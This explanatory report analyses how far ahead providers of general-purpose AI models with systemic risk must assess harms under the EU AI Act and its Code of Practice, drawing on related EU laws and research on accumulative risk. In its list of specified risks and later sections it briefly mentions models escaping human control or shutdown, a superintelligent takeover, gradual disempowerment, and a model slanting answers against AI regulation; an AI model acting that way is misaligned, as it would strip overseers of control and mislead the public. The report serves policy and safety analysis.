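# Long-term systemic risk assessment for general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

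## What the AI Act requires of providers whose models pose systemic risk

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. A shorter chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Companies with the most advanced of these models must also assess and mitigate systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of harm on the scale of a whole market or society. Some of that harm could take years to appear, and long-term systemic risk assessment is the attempt to judge it in advance.

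The duty falls on the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider may be based outside the EU and may offer the model for free. A firm that adapts somebody else's model seldom becomes a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission is the EU's executive, and its AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models.

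### How the Act defines systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk using two simpler terms, risk and high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the official wording of all three. Risk combines the probability that a harm occurs with the severity of that harm, so an assessor must estimate both for each harm. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, with no list of skills or test score, and it rises whenever a developer releases a more advanced model.

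The definition of systemic risk has three parts. First, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. On a strict reading, this excludes any harm that an old or weak model could cause just as well. Ordinary spam would not count, since almost any language model can write it, but finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a power grid's software may count if only the leading models can do it. The boundary is less clear than this, however, because the examples on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page include discriminatory content and harmful bias, which weak models also produce. Recitals are the numbered preamble of an EU law and guide how courts and officials read its articles.

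The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, meaning the common market of the member states. This impact can result either from the models' reach or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's health or safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. The word "foreseeable" is important for long-term assessment because it includes harms that have not happened yet.

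Finally, the harm must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the provider, through the firms that build the model into their products, to the people who use those products. A defect in the model may therefore affect a bank, a hospital and a school at the same time, even if they bought different products built on it.

Recital 110 also indicates the scale of harm legislators had in mind: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, or a chain reaction that affects an entire city. According to the recital, systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in the model's life.

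### Which models count, and how the Commission learns of them

Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model counts as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Providers and officials are to judge whether a model has high-impact capabilities using suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Commission can decide on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

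Because benchmark results can be disputed, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and the total used in training is the model's training compute. This threshold is a hundred times the 10^23 operations that the Commission's guidelines use as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

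*Recital 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes compute as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities. It is a practical measure because a provider can count operations during training, before anyone knows all that the model will be able to do. The count is cumulative. Suppose a provider uses 6 × 10^24 operations for initial training, 3 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data and 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular uses. No single activity reaches the threshold, but the total, 1.1 × 10^25, exceeds it.

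The compute threshold can be wrong in both directions. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same compute, so a model below the threshold may match one above it. The Commission can designate such a model after weighing criteria such as the number of business and end users, the quality or size of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. A model above the threshold may also be unremarkable. This will happen more often over time, because the threshold is fixed while the definition of high-impact capabilities changes with the most advanced models. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces.

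Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Notification can therefore come before training ends. The provider may argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, including while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider is told of the decision. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk.

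### The four duties

Article 55(1), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, gives these providers four duties.

- They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and the provider has to document it.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", along with the sources of those risks, whether they stem from the development of the model, its placing on the market or its use.
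- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures.
- They must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, with adequate cybersecurity.

A multi-year assessment falls mainly under the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Evaluations provide evidence for it, but only about the model as it was when tested, while incident reporting provides evidence about events. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A harm that builds up through millions of small effects may never produce an event that meets this definition, so providers relying on incident reports alone would probably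 miss it.

These obligations are in addition to those that Articles 53 and 54 place on every provider of a general-purpose model, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of those general obligations, unless the model presents systemic risk.

Article 55 sets out what providers must achieve but largely leaves the method open. A provider can show compliance in three ways. Once a European harmonised standard exists, the provider can follow it and is then legally presumed to comply with the obligations the standard covers. Until then, it can rely on a code of practice. It can also develop its own adequate means of compliance and submit them to the Commission for assessment.

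### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns systemic risk, and "the Code" below means that chapter. The Code turns the four duties into ten commitments, each with more detailed measures (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

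Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. The number of signatories overstates how many companies are carrying out systemic risk assessments, because many of them make smaller models and signed because of the other two chapters, which cover the only obligations that apply to them.

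By signing the Code, a company only promises to follow it. Following it is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, because the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this. But Samwald and colleagues state in their opening objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", and only compliance with harmonised standards gives a provider a presumption of conformity. The AI Office could therefore still find that a signatory has broken the Act. A company that has not signed may be fully compliant, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own method is good enough.

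Each signatory writes a Framework describing how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk across its models. In a Model Report, it tells the AI Office what it found for one model and why it considers the risks acceptable. A four-step cycle leads from the Framework to the Model Report. Suppose, for example, that a provider is about to release a model that is unusually good at programming.

The provider first identifies the systemic risks that could stem from the model and writes scenarios for them, such as a criminal group using the model to break into hospital networks. It then analyses each risk by gathering background information, testing the model, tracing the path from the model to the harm, and estimating probability and severity. Next it judges whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for error and later change. It normally does this by comparing the model with risk tiers,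 which are measurable levels of capability set in its Framework. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider mitigates it, perhaps by limiting the model to vetted users, and repeats the process from the beginning, since changes to the model or its release plan may change the risks.

A signatory completes this full cycle at least once before placing the model on the market, and again when it must update the Model Report because of certain changes. It may reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still valid. Between full cycles, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses. It also gathers information on how the released model behaves, which the Code calls post-market monitoring.

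Every signatory with a model in the category must take four specified systemic risks through the cycle, whatever else it finds:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model helps cause an attack or accident, for example by making such weapons easier for a novice to obtain or more destructive in the hands of an expert.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
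- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

Beyond these, the signatory has to draw up its own list of candidate risks from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, and the concentration of power. The signatory initially decides which of these are systemic for its model. That discretion matters for long-term work because many of the harms that would build up slowly are among the examples, not the four specified risks.

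### Dates, and what the 2026 Omnibus changed

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. During the year between, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, an allowance that has now ended. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. For general-purpose models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025, the Act applies only from 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page.

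The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and postponed parts of the AI Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the main delay concerns high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems for sensitive uses or in regulated products, whose obligations now start in December 2027 or August 2028. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which compares the old and new texts, shows no change to Articles 51, 52 or 55, so the rules on classification and notification and the four duties remain the same.

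The Commission now assesses whether a code of practice is adequate under Article 56(6), and the AI Board, which used to share that task with the AI Office, gives an opinion instead. The AI Office is also now the sole supervisor of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, so the office that reads a company's Model Report will usually supervise the company's chatbot too.

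### Why a horizon of years is a separate problem

In a hypothetical case, a provider sells a model from January 2027 to the end of June 2028. The provider completes the cycle before release, finds the risks acceptable, monitors the model and sees no serious incident. During that time, a welfare agency lets its experienced caseworkers go and rebuilds its procedures around the model's summaries. Teenagers get used to asking the model before they ask anyone else. The provider trains its next model partly on text this one wrote, which passes on some of its biases. Under the Code, post-market monitoring stops when the provider withdraws the model from sale, but in 2033 the agency may still have nobody who can decide a difficult case without a machine.

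## How far ahead providers must look under the Act and the Code

Neither the Act nor the Code says how many years ahead a provider must look, but their wording supports a fairly definite answer to whether the provider in that example legally had to consider 2033. A provider must consider a harm that is years away if it can reasonably foresee the harm and the harm would stem from its own model, though it can put less effort into harms that are less likely or less severe. For models that do not exist yet, a signatory to the Code must give the AI Office forecasts but not a full assessment. A provider's lawyers could contest parts of this reading, and courts have had little chance to rule on it because enforcement began only in August 2026.

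### The periods in the Code

Many provisions of the Code call for signatories to look ahead, but most don't specify how far. The table begins with the provisions that contain a number.

| Provision | What the signatory does | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 7.3(4) | Describes in the Model Report how it intends to develop the model further, how later models may differ and what new safeguards it plans | Next six months |
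| Measure 7.6, regular updates | Sends the AI Office an updated Model Report for its most capable models, with some exceptions | At least every six months |
| Measure 1.3 | Assesses whether its Framework is still adequate, given how it expects to develop, offer and use its models | At least every 12 months, looking 12 months ahead |
| Measure 3.5 and glossary | Monitors the model after release | Until it withdraws the model from the market |
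| Measure 4.2 | Takes action before going ahead if it can foresee that the risks will stop being acceptable | "Soon", with no definition |
| Measure 1.1(2)(c) | Gives tier timelines, meaning estimates of when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its models have reached | No limit |
| Measure 3.1(6) | May forecast general trends, such as compute use and data availability, as background information | None stated |
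| Measure 4.1 | Leaves a safety margin for, among other things, later gains in capability | None stated |
| Measure 6.1 | Decides which attackers to protect the model against, given its current and expected capabilities | None stated |
| Measure 7.1(2) | Describes how it expects people to use the model | None stated |
| Measure 7.2(2) | Names the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold | None stated |
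| Measure 7.6, early updates | Updates the Model Report if the model's capabilities or use will change materially | None stated |
| Appendix 3.3(3) | Considers the probability that its safeguards will become more or less effective | None stated |
| Recital (g) | Extrapolates trends in adoption and research when identifying risks | None stated |

Only the top three rows contain a number, and none of these numbers limits how late a harm may occur. Measure 7.6 sets an interval between reports, and the six months in Measure 7.3(4) apply to a company's development plans. The 12 months in Measure 1.3 come closest to an assessment horizon, but they cover how the company expects to develop, offer and use its models, and the effects of that use may appear much later. If a provider releases a model on 15 January 2027, its first yearly Framework assessment is due by 15 January 2028 and must take account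 of expected use up to January 2029. If hospitals are expected to train junior doctors with the model during 2028, that use falls within the 12 months, even though a shortage of doctors who can diagnose without the model might not appear until 2035.

The word "soon" in Measure 4.2 refers to when a risk becomes unacceptable, which may be long before anyone suffers harm. A builder who puts asbestos in a school creates an unacceptable risk on the day of installation, although the illnesses come decades later. Similarly, a provider cannot dismiss a harm in 2033 as too distant if the use that would cause it begins this year. But if the danger depends on a later change, such as an upgrade planned for 2030, a signatory could fairly say that three years away is not "soon".

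The update schedule suits sudden changes better than slow ones. The six-monthly update applies only to a signatory's most capable models on the market, so an older model drops out of the schedule even if thousands of firms still depend on it. The duty to update also lapses while the model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) and affordances (roughly, what its tools and setting allow it to do) stay the same. But a slow harm may develop as society changes around an unchanged model.

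A signatory must still update the report if the model's use changes materially, but nobody else is obliged to notice the change. Use that grows by 2 per cent a month may never look materially different from one month to the next, yet it more than triples in five years.

Some duties outlast post-market monitoring. Security measures continue until the provider publishes or securely deletes the model's parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model). Signatories must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, and documentation of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. The AI Office could therefore still ask in 2033 for the documents behind an assessment from January 2027, although the duty to monitor the model ended in mid-2028.

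### Recital (g) and the precautionary principle

Recital (g) of the Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks on which the scientific data are too few or too poor for a complete assessment. Under the recital, signatories should therefore take into account "the extrapolation of current adoption rates and research and development trajectories" when they identify systemic risks.

The precautionary principle has no universally accepted definition, according to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*. Several versions share the idea that, where there is a threat of serious damage to health or the environment, a lack of scientific certainty should not be a reason for failing to prevent it. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a case about an antibiotic in animal feed, the Court of First Instance held that authorities may act before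 scientists have fully proved a risk, but not on the basis of a purely hypothetical risk. By analogy, a provider need not investigate every imaginable future, only those where there is some evidence that the path to harm is real, and a trend can be such evidence.

A signatory that extrapolates may list a risk before the model's current use would justify it. Suppose an AI tutor has 20 million users in the EU and the number doubles every year. A risk to children's learning that looks modest today could affect 80 million people in two years and 160 million in three. If the doubling continued, the tutor would have 640 million users after five years, more than the EU's population of about 450 million. Adoption must therefore slow at some point, and the assessor has to say when and why.

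Of the recital's two trends, adoption rates mostly concern models already in use, while research and development trajectories concern what later models will be able to do. By including both, the drafters made clear that a signatory should account for changes in the technology when identifying risks.

On its own, the recital is nonetheless weak support for a long horizon. It covers identifying risks but does not mention estimating them or deciding whether they are acceptable. As a recital, it creates no separate commitment, and it does not specify how far to extend a trend. Recital (d) helps somewhat in practice, because signatories and the AI Office are to treat information about future developments as subject to change. A company that gives an honest forecast in 2027 should therefore not have to defend it as a promise in 2030.

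### What "reasonably foreseeable" covers

Much of the argument about a multi-year duty depends on the words "reasonably foreseeable" in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Act does not define this phrase. It defines only the narrower "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and only for AI systems. On an ordinary reading, the words limit what a provider must know but set no fixed time limit. "Reasonably" suggests an objective standard based on what a competent provider could have anticipated from the information available, rather than what the particular company actually considered.

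How far in the future a harm lies still matters, because later harms usually depend on more assumptions. In the welfare agency example, the harm occurs only if agencies adopt the model widely, let experienced staff go and then fail to train replacements. If each step has a 70 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the whole chain has a chance of about 34 per cent, which would be hard to call unforeseeable. A chain of eight such steps has a chance of less than 6 per cent. The provider could then argue much more convincingly that it could not reasonably foresee the outcome, though it might still have to consider the harm if it were grave enough.

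The standard also depends on how thoroughly a provider has researched the risk. Under Measure 3.1, signatories gather background information on each systemic risk through methods such as literature reviews, forecasts and expert interviews. A provider that could have found a well-supported prediction of a harm in an ordinary literature review will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

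What is foreseeable also changes over time. The sociologist Charles Perrow remarked that nuclear power had not yet had enough time to "express" itself, so its dangers were hard to predict. Carey (2025) cites this remark in *Regulating Uncertainty* and thinks the same is true of AI. If so, some harms that a provider could not foresee at release will become foreseeable after two years of use, and the provider must then include them in its next assessment.

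### The case for a multi-year duty

Article 55(1)(b) (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to assess "possible systemic risks" and sets no limit on how far in the future the harm may occur. Read together with the definition of systemic risk, this duty covers any reasonably foreseeable harm of sufficient scale that stems from a model's development, release or use.

The kinds of harm that legislators included also suggest that providers must look more than a year ahead. Recital 110 applies "actual or reasonably foreseeable" to effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security, as well as to major accidents. Damage to a democracy's institutions, or a whole profession's loss of skill, normally takes years, while a chemical accident can happen in an afternoon. If providers could ignore everything beyond the next 12 months, they would miss much of what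 the definition includes under "society as a whole".

The Code also gives some support for long-term assessment. Samwald and colleagues include effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse, because they create persistent changes, among the characteristics that help a signatory recognise a systemic risk. An assessor cannot judge whether a change will persist by looking only at the period in which it begins. Recital (i) also calls for the Code to be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, so that it remains "future-proof".

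Supporters of a long horizon also cite the duty to assess risks continuously "along the entire model's lifecycle", a phrase in the European Commission's *Recital 114*. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an opponent can say that the duty ends when the lifecycle does. But the phrase concerns when the provider must assess risks and does not limit how far ahead the assessment looks. An engineer may inspect a bridge only during construction and still have to ask whether it will stand for 50 years.

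### Objections to the long reading

The duty covers risks that stem from the provider's own model, even if the model is not the only cause. The agency's trouble in 2033 will also be due to its managers, its budget and probably other companies' models, but few large social harms have a single cause. The Code's glossary defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to it "alone or in combination with other factors". The Code's list of possible sources includes interactions with other AI models and the vulnerability of the environment the model enters.

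Carey makes a related contrast with finance, where systemic risk usually means that a failure spreads through connections inside the financial system. Many of the risks from general-purpose models arise instead from how the models interact with society, so mixed causes are normal.

Article 55 refers to the use of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", in the plural. This could cover harms to which several providers contribute, although the plural may simply match "providers" at the start of the sentence. The Code is narrower and refers to risks stemming from "the model".

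The objection holds against assessing a model for harm done by its successors. If a provider releases a much more powerful model in 2031, the harm that model does will not normally stem from the one released in 2027. An exception would be a 2027 model that helped to build its successor, and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Otherwise, later models belong in the Framework, where the signatory gives its tier timelines, which are estimates of when a dangerous capability may arrive. It assesses the harm in full only when it has a model to assess.

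A more difficult objection is that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, a standard that moves with the most advanced models. A cheap model in 2030 may be able to do what only a leading model can do in 2027, so a harm that arrives in 2033 may by then have little to do with the leading models. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code favour a strict reading. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they ask the Commission to make clear that the obligations apply only to risks specific to "the frontier of capabilities".

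This objection is strong where weaker models would cause the same harm a little later anyway, because the provider of the leading model could then say it is responsible only for the harm coming sooner. The objection is much weaker where the damage begins while the model is still among the most capable. If a hospital system closes its training programme in 2028 because of what only the leading models can do, those capabilities caused the closure, even if every model on the market can do the same by the time patients suffer. An assessor should therefore ask when the decisive change happens as well as when the harm appears.

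Proportionality is another reason for a shorter horizon. Article 56 of the AI Act requires measures in codes of practice to be proportionate to the risks and to take account of their severity and probability. Carey argues that the Act gives up proportionality by sorting general-purpose models into only two classes, those with systemic risk and those without. That is a fair criticism of the classification, but Article 56 restores proportionality for the measures that apply afterwards.

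However, proportionality mainly affects the depth of an assessment. According to recital (c) of the Code, it governs how closely a signatory examines a risk and how much detail it writes down. A provider might give 40 pages to cyber attacks and two to the distant risk that people lose skills. But it can hardly skip the distant risk, because it needs a rough idea of the probability and severity to know how much work would be proportionate. Distant risks are also not always smaller. An irreversible harm may be more severe than one that a government can repair within a month, and many harms become more likely over longer periods.

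Finally, opponents can point out that the Code sets no multi-year period for assessing harm, although it sets periods of five and ten years for keeping records. This omission does count against any claim that the law requires a ten-year assessment. It counts equally against a claim that providers may stop at 12 months, because the Code doesn't set that limit either. A single period would also have fitted badly, because a cyber attack can follow a release within days, while a change in how children learn may take a decade to measure.

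Providers therefore largely decide for themselves how far ahead they must look. Carey complains more broadly that the Act leaves private companies to decide much of what systemic risk means, and the time horizon is a good example. The Code leaves the period open even for the four specified risks. The AI Office would have a good case against a provider that ignored a well-documented harm because it was three years away, but not against one that gave sensible reasons for looking five years ahead instead of ten.

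A later version of the Code could specify how far ahead providers must look. Under Article 56(8), the AI Office must encourage the review and adaptation of codes as appropriate, and the chairs propose a regular cycle, such as every two years, in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page. On a two-year cycle, the Code would go through several versions within the period covered by an assessment that looks ten years ahead, which is a reason to justify that period mainly from the Act.

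### Providers that have not signed the Code

Meta is not on the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code, so it does not have to follow any of the periods in the table. It does not have to give the AI Office tier timelines, a six-monthly report or a description of its plans for the next six months. It must still meet every obligation in Article 55 for any of its models with systemic risk. The argument for considering late harms comes mainly from the Act's own words, so it applies to Meta as much as to a signatory.

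The European Commission expects a provider that has not signed the Code to show compliance through other means. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. The Code therefore influences companies that have rejected it. A non-signatory that considers no future developments would have to explain why its method is adequate when signatories must take account of at least the next 12 months of development and use. Non-signatories are free to organise the work differently, for instance by replacing yearly Framework assessments with a five-year assessment that they review whenever use of the model doubles.

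Under the old Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code by implementing act (a binding measure that fills in the details of a law), which would give it general validity within the EU and so extend it to everyone. The European Union's Omnibus of July 2026 replaced that paragraph and removed the power. The Commission can still set common rules under Article 56(9) if a code proves inadequate. Unless it does, the Code's periods do not bind providers that have not accepted them.

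### Other EU laws with long horizons

EU legislators have dealt with slow harm more openly in other laws. Directive 2001/18/EC governs the release of genetically modified organisms, such as crops. A company that wants to sell one must submit an environmental risk assessment and obtain consent. Annex II requires an analysis of "cumulative long-term effects", which it describes as the accumulated effects of consents on health and the environment. Its examples include soil fertility, the food chain and resistance to antibiotics. The annex also covers delayed effects, which may become apparent only after the release has ended. Consent lasts for at most ten years, and a company seeking renewal must report its monitoring results.

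The welfare agency example fits the idea of a delayed effect almost exactly, because the harm appears after the provider has withdrawn the model. The directive also offers weak support for the opposite view, that Article 55 does not require long-term assessment. A provider's lawyer could argue that EU legislators write "long-term" when they mean it and did not write it in Article 55, but that article leaves almost every question of method open, including ones that providers plainly have to answer.

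The comparison is less helpful on how to carry out the assessment. An assessor can compare a modified maize plant with the unmodified plant it came from, but a society that has adopted a new AI model has no equally clear baseline. The directive also covers effects that accumulate over many consents, and authorities can see those consents because they grant them. An AI provider knows its own model and much less about other providers' models, so the AI Office is better placed than any single company to judge the combined effect.

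Solvency II, the EU's law on the finances of insurers, requires them to consider risks over both a short and a long period. Its capital requirement covers one year, and insurers must hold enough capital to survive losses so severe that they should occur only once in 200 years. Each insurer must also regularly carry out its own risk and solvency assessment, which covers its particular risks and business strategy.

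Directive (EU) 2025/2 adds climate scenarios to that assessment, and member states must apply the change from 30 January 2027. An insurer with material exposure to climate risk will have to specify at least two long-term scenarios, one in which global warming stays below 2°C and one in which it goes significantly higher. At least every three years, the insurer must analyse how each would affect its business. Small and non-complex insurers need not specify the scenarios.

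Of the three laws, this is probably the most useful precedent for AI. It shows that one duty can include both a short-term calculation and a long-range analysis, and that the long-range analysis need not be as frequent or precise. Insurers first assess whether their exposure is material, which limits the burden and is one way to keep a long horizon proportionate. Two differences weaken the comparison. Insurers have a strong reason to take these threats seriously because their own survival is at stake, while much of the harm from an AI model would fall on other people. Insurers can also use climate scientists' widely used temperature scenarios, while AI providers have no equally established scenarios for the spread of AI through society.

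The Digital Services Act is closest to the AI Act in subject but addresses the distant future least. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services once the Commission has designated them as very large. They must do this at least once a year and before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on matters such as fundamental rights, elections and mental well-being. As Carey notes, it does not define systemic risk, and it does not specify how many years ahead providers must look.

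Repeating the assessment every year can make up for part of that gap. A platform that slowly harms its users' mental health must reassess its risks every year for as long as it remains very large, and each assessment can use another year of data on the same service. By contrast, a provider may sell a model, and so have to monitor it, for only 18 months, so an assessment from 2027 or 2028 has to cover a harm that will appear in 2033.

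## Choosing the risks, the period and the scenarios to assess

A provider looking ahead to 2033 cannot study every harm that might occur by then, so it has to choose which risks to examine, whether to examine one model or several, how many years to cover, and which paths from model to harm to write down. These choices make up the scoping step and limit the rest of the assessment. For example, a provider won't design a survey that could detect caseworkers losing their skills if none of its scenarios include that loss.

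### Drawing up the list of risks

A signatory must consider risks it identifies itself as well as the four specified risks. Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, it examines the nature and sources of each of these before deciding which are systemic. The examples in Appendix 1.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* are only a few words each, such as "economic security", so a signatory needs a fuller list.

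*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk drawn from academic literature. The categories are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. The sources include unclear responsibility and harm that people struggle to recognise. The researchers searched three databases for fixed phrases such as "systemic risk" and "societal impact", which returned a higher share of relevant results than looser terms. Three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts of 1,781 documents and selected 86.

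The taxonomy is a good checklist but weak evidence of which risks are plausible or important. Uuk and colleagues recorded the risks described in the literature without judging their plausibility, and they listed the categories alphabetically. They also took some of their search terms from the Act, so the large overlap with the Code does not independently confirm the Code's list. The differences are more useful. The taxonomy has separate categories for governance failure and irreversible change, neither of which is among the Code's examples. The search covered only documents in English and dates from 2024, so an assessor also has to add newer work.

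### Sorting the risks by time

The same risk can lead to harm quickly or over many years. Risks to democracy, for example, include both a forged video on the eve of an election and a ten-year decline in local reporting. It is therefore better to sort the paths to harm by timing than to sort the risks themselves, even if one risk then appears in several groups.

Some harms are sudden and require a capability that the provider's models do not yet have, such as the ability to guide an amateur group through shutting down a national power grid. The risk from the provider's models stays close to zero until one of them has the capability, and may then rise within days of release. The assessor most needs to know when that will happen, which tier timelines are meant to estimate.

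Other harms grow with the number of users. A slight slant in a chatbot's answers matters little if a thousand people read them but a great deal if 100 million do. When the provider corrects the slant, or the users leave, most of the harm stops.

Accumulative harms also grow with use, but they persist after use stops. Suppose that reliance on a model causes 10,000 caseworkers a year to lose a skill, and that a tenth of those without the skill regain it each year. After five years, about 41,000 lack it. If the provider then withdraws the model, about 24,000 still lack it five years later. If nine tenths regained the skill each year instead, the number without it would never go much above 11,000 and would fall to about 1,100 within a year of withdrawal. The speed of recovery therefore determines whether a harm is accumulative in practice, and assessors should try to estimate it early.

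The Code lists six contributing characteristics that help a signatory recognise a systemic risk. High velocity and asymmetric impact, in which a few people or events cause disproportionate harm, mostly fit sudden harms. Dependence on reach fits harms that grow with use. Accumulative harms are often compounding or cascading (they set off other risks) and difficult or impossible to reverse. Dependence on capability can apply to all three groups. The list has an entry for risks that materialise quickly but none for risks that materialise too slowly for people to notice, so an assessor who ranks risks by how many characteristics they have will tend to rank slow harms too low.

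*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, gives the most detailed guidance on harms that grow with use. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, which excludes people who only read an article the model wrote. Its main concern is bias. A model that tends to argue against AI regulation whenever a user raises the subject might sway only a few people in a thousand, but across millions of users this could affect public debate. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues expect such harms to be less severe than those from dangerous capabilities but "almost certainly materialising right now". They infer this from how widely the models are used, without measuring the harm.

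Röttger and colleagues also stress that a model need not be among the most capable to cause this kind of harm. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so a provider could use it to justify leaving political bias off its list. The provider should first ask why people rely on the model. If voters trust it with political questions because it answers them much better than older models did, its advanced capabilities contribute to the risk. The third draft of the Code, which Röttger and colleagues reviewed, listed risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination for "potential consideration". The final version gives these risks more weight, since signatories must draw upon them when compiling their lists.

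### Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that ends or permanently cripples civilisation. Accumulative risk builds through smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic instability, that weaken society until a modest shock it could once have absorbed causes collapse.

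Kasirzadeh is concerned with existential catastrophe, but the Act's threshold for systemic risk is far lower, so an assessor can use the mechanism without accepting that it would go that far. The final shock may have nothing to do with AI. If a welfare agency fails during a recession because nobody there can decide cases without a model, investigators may blame the recession. The theory is less helpful for judging how close a society is to breaking point, since Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the critical thresholds. Some accumulative harms need no shock, such as a profession running out of people who know how to do the work.

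In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how AI could cause such an erosion without any system seeking power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, artists and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to serve people, and people lose the means to pressure institutions through strikes or spending. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens. When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to resist losing it in others, because companies that gain economic power can use it to influence policy and public opinion.

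Two details of the argument are especially useful for a five-year assessment. First, firms and individuals may stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it, so the damage can begin before AI is good enough to do so. Second, the economy may grow strongly throughout, so an assessor who looks only at output and productivity could miss the damage.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, doubts that the process would disempower everyone. People would lose wages but still own capital, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earn. The post considers it more likely that power would become concentrated among a small number of owners and officials. Its guess is that all humans losing power, even though developers have worked out how to make AI follow human intentions, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe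 from misaligned AI.

One of the paper's authors answered a related objection in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, arguing that people might still fail to solve collective problems such as an arms race even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative. The author was not certain, and thought the outcome depended on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

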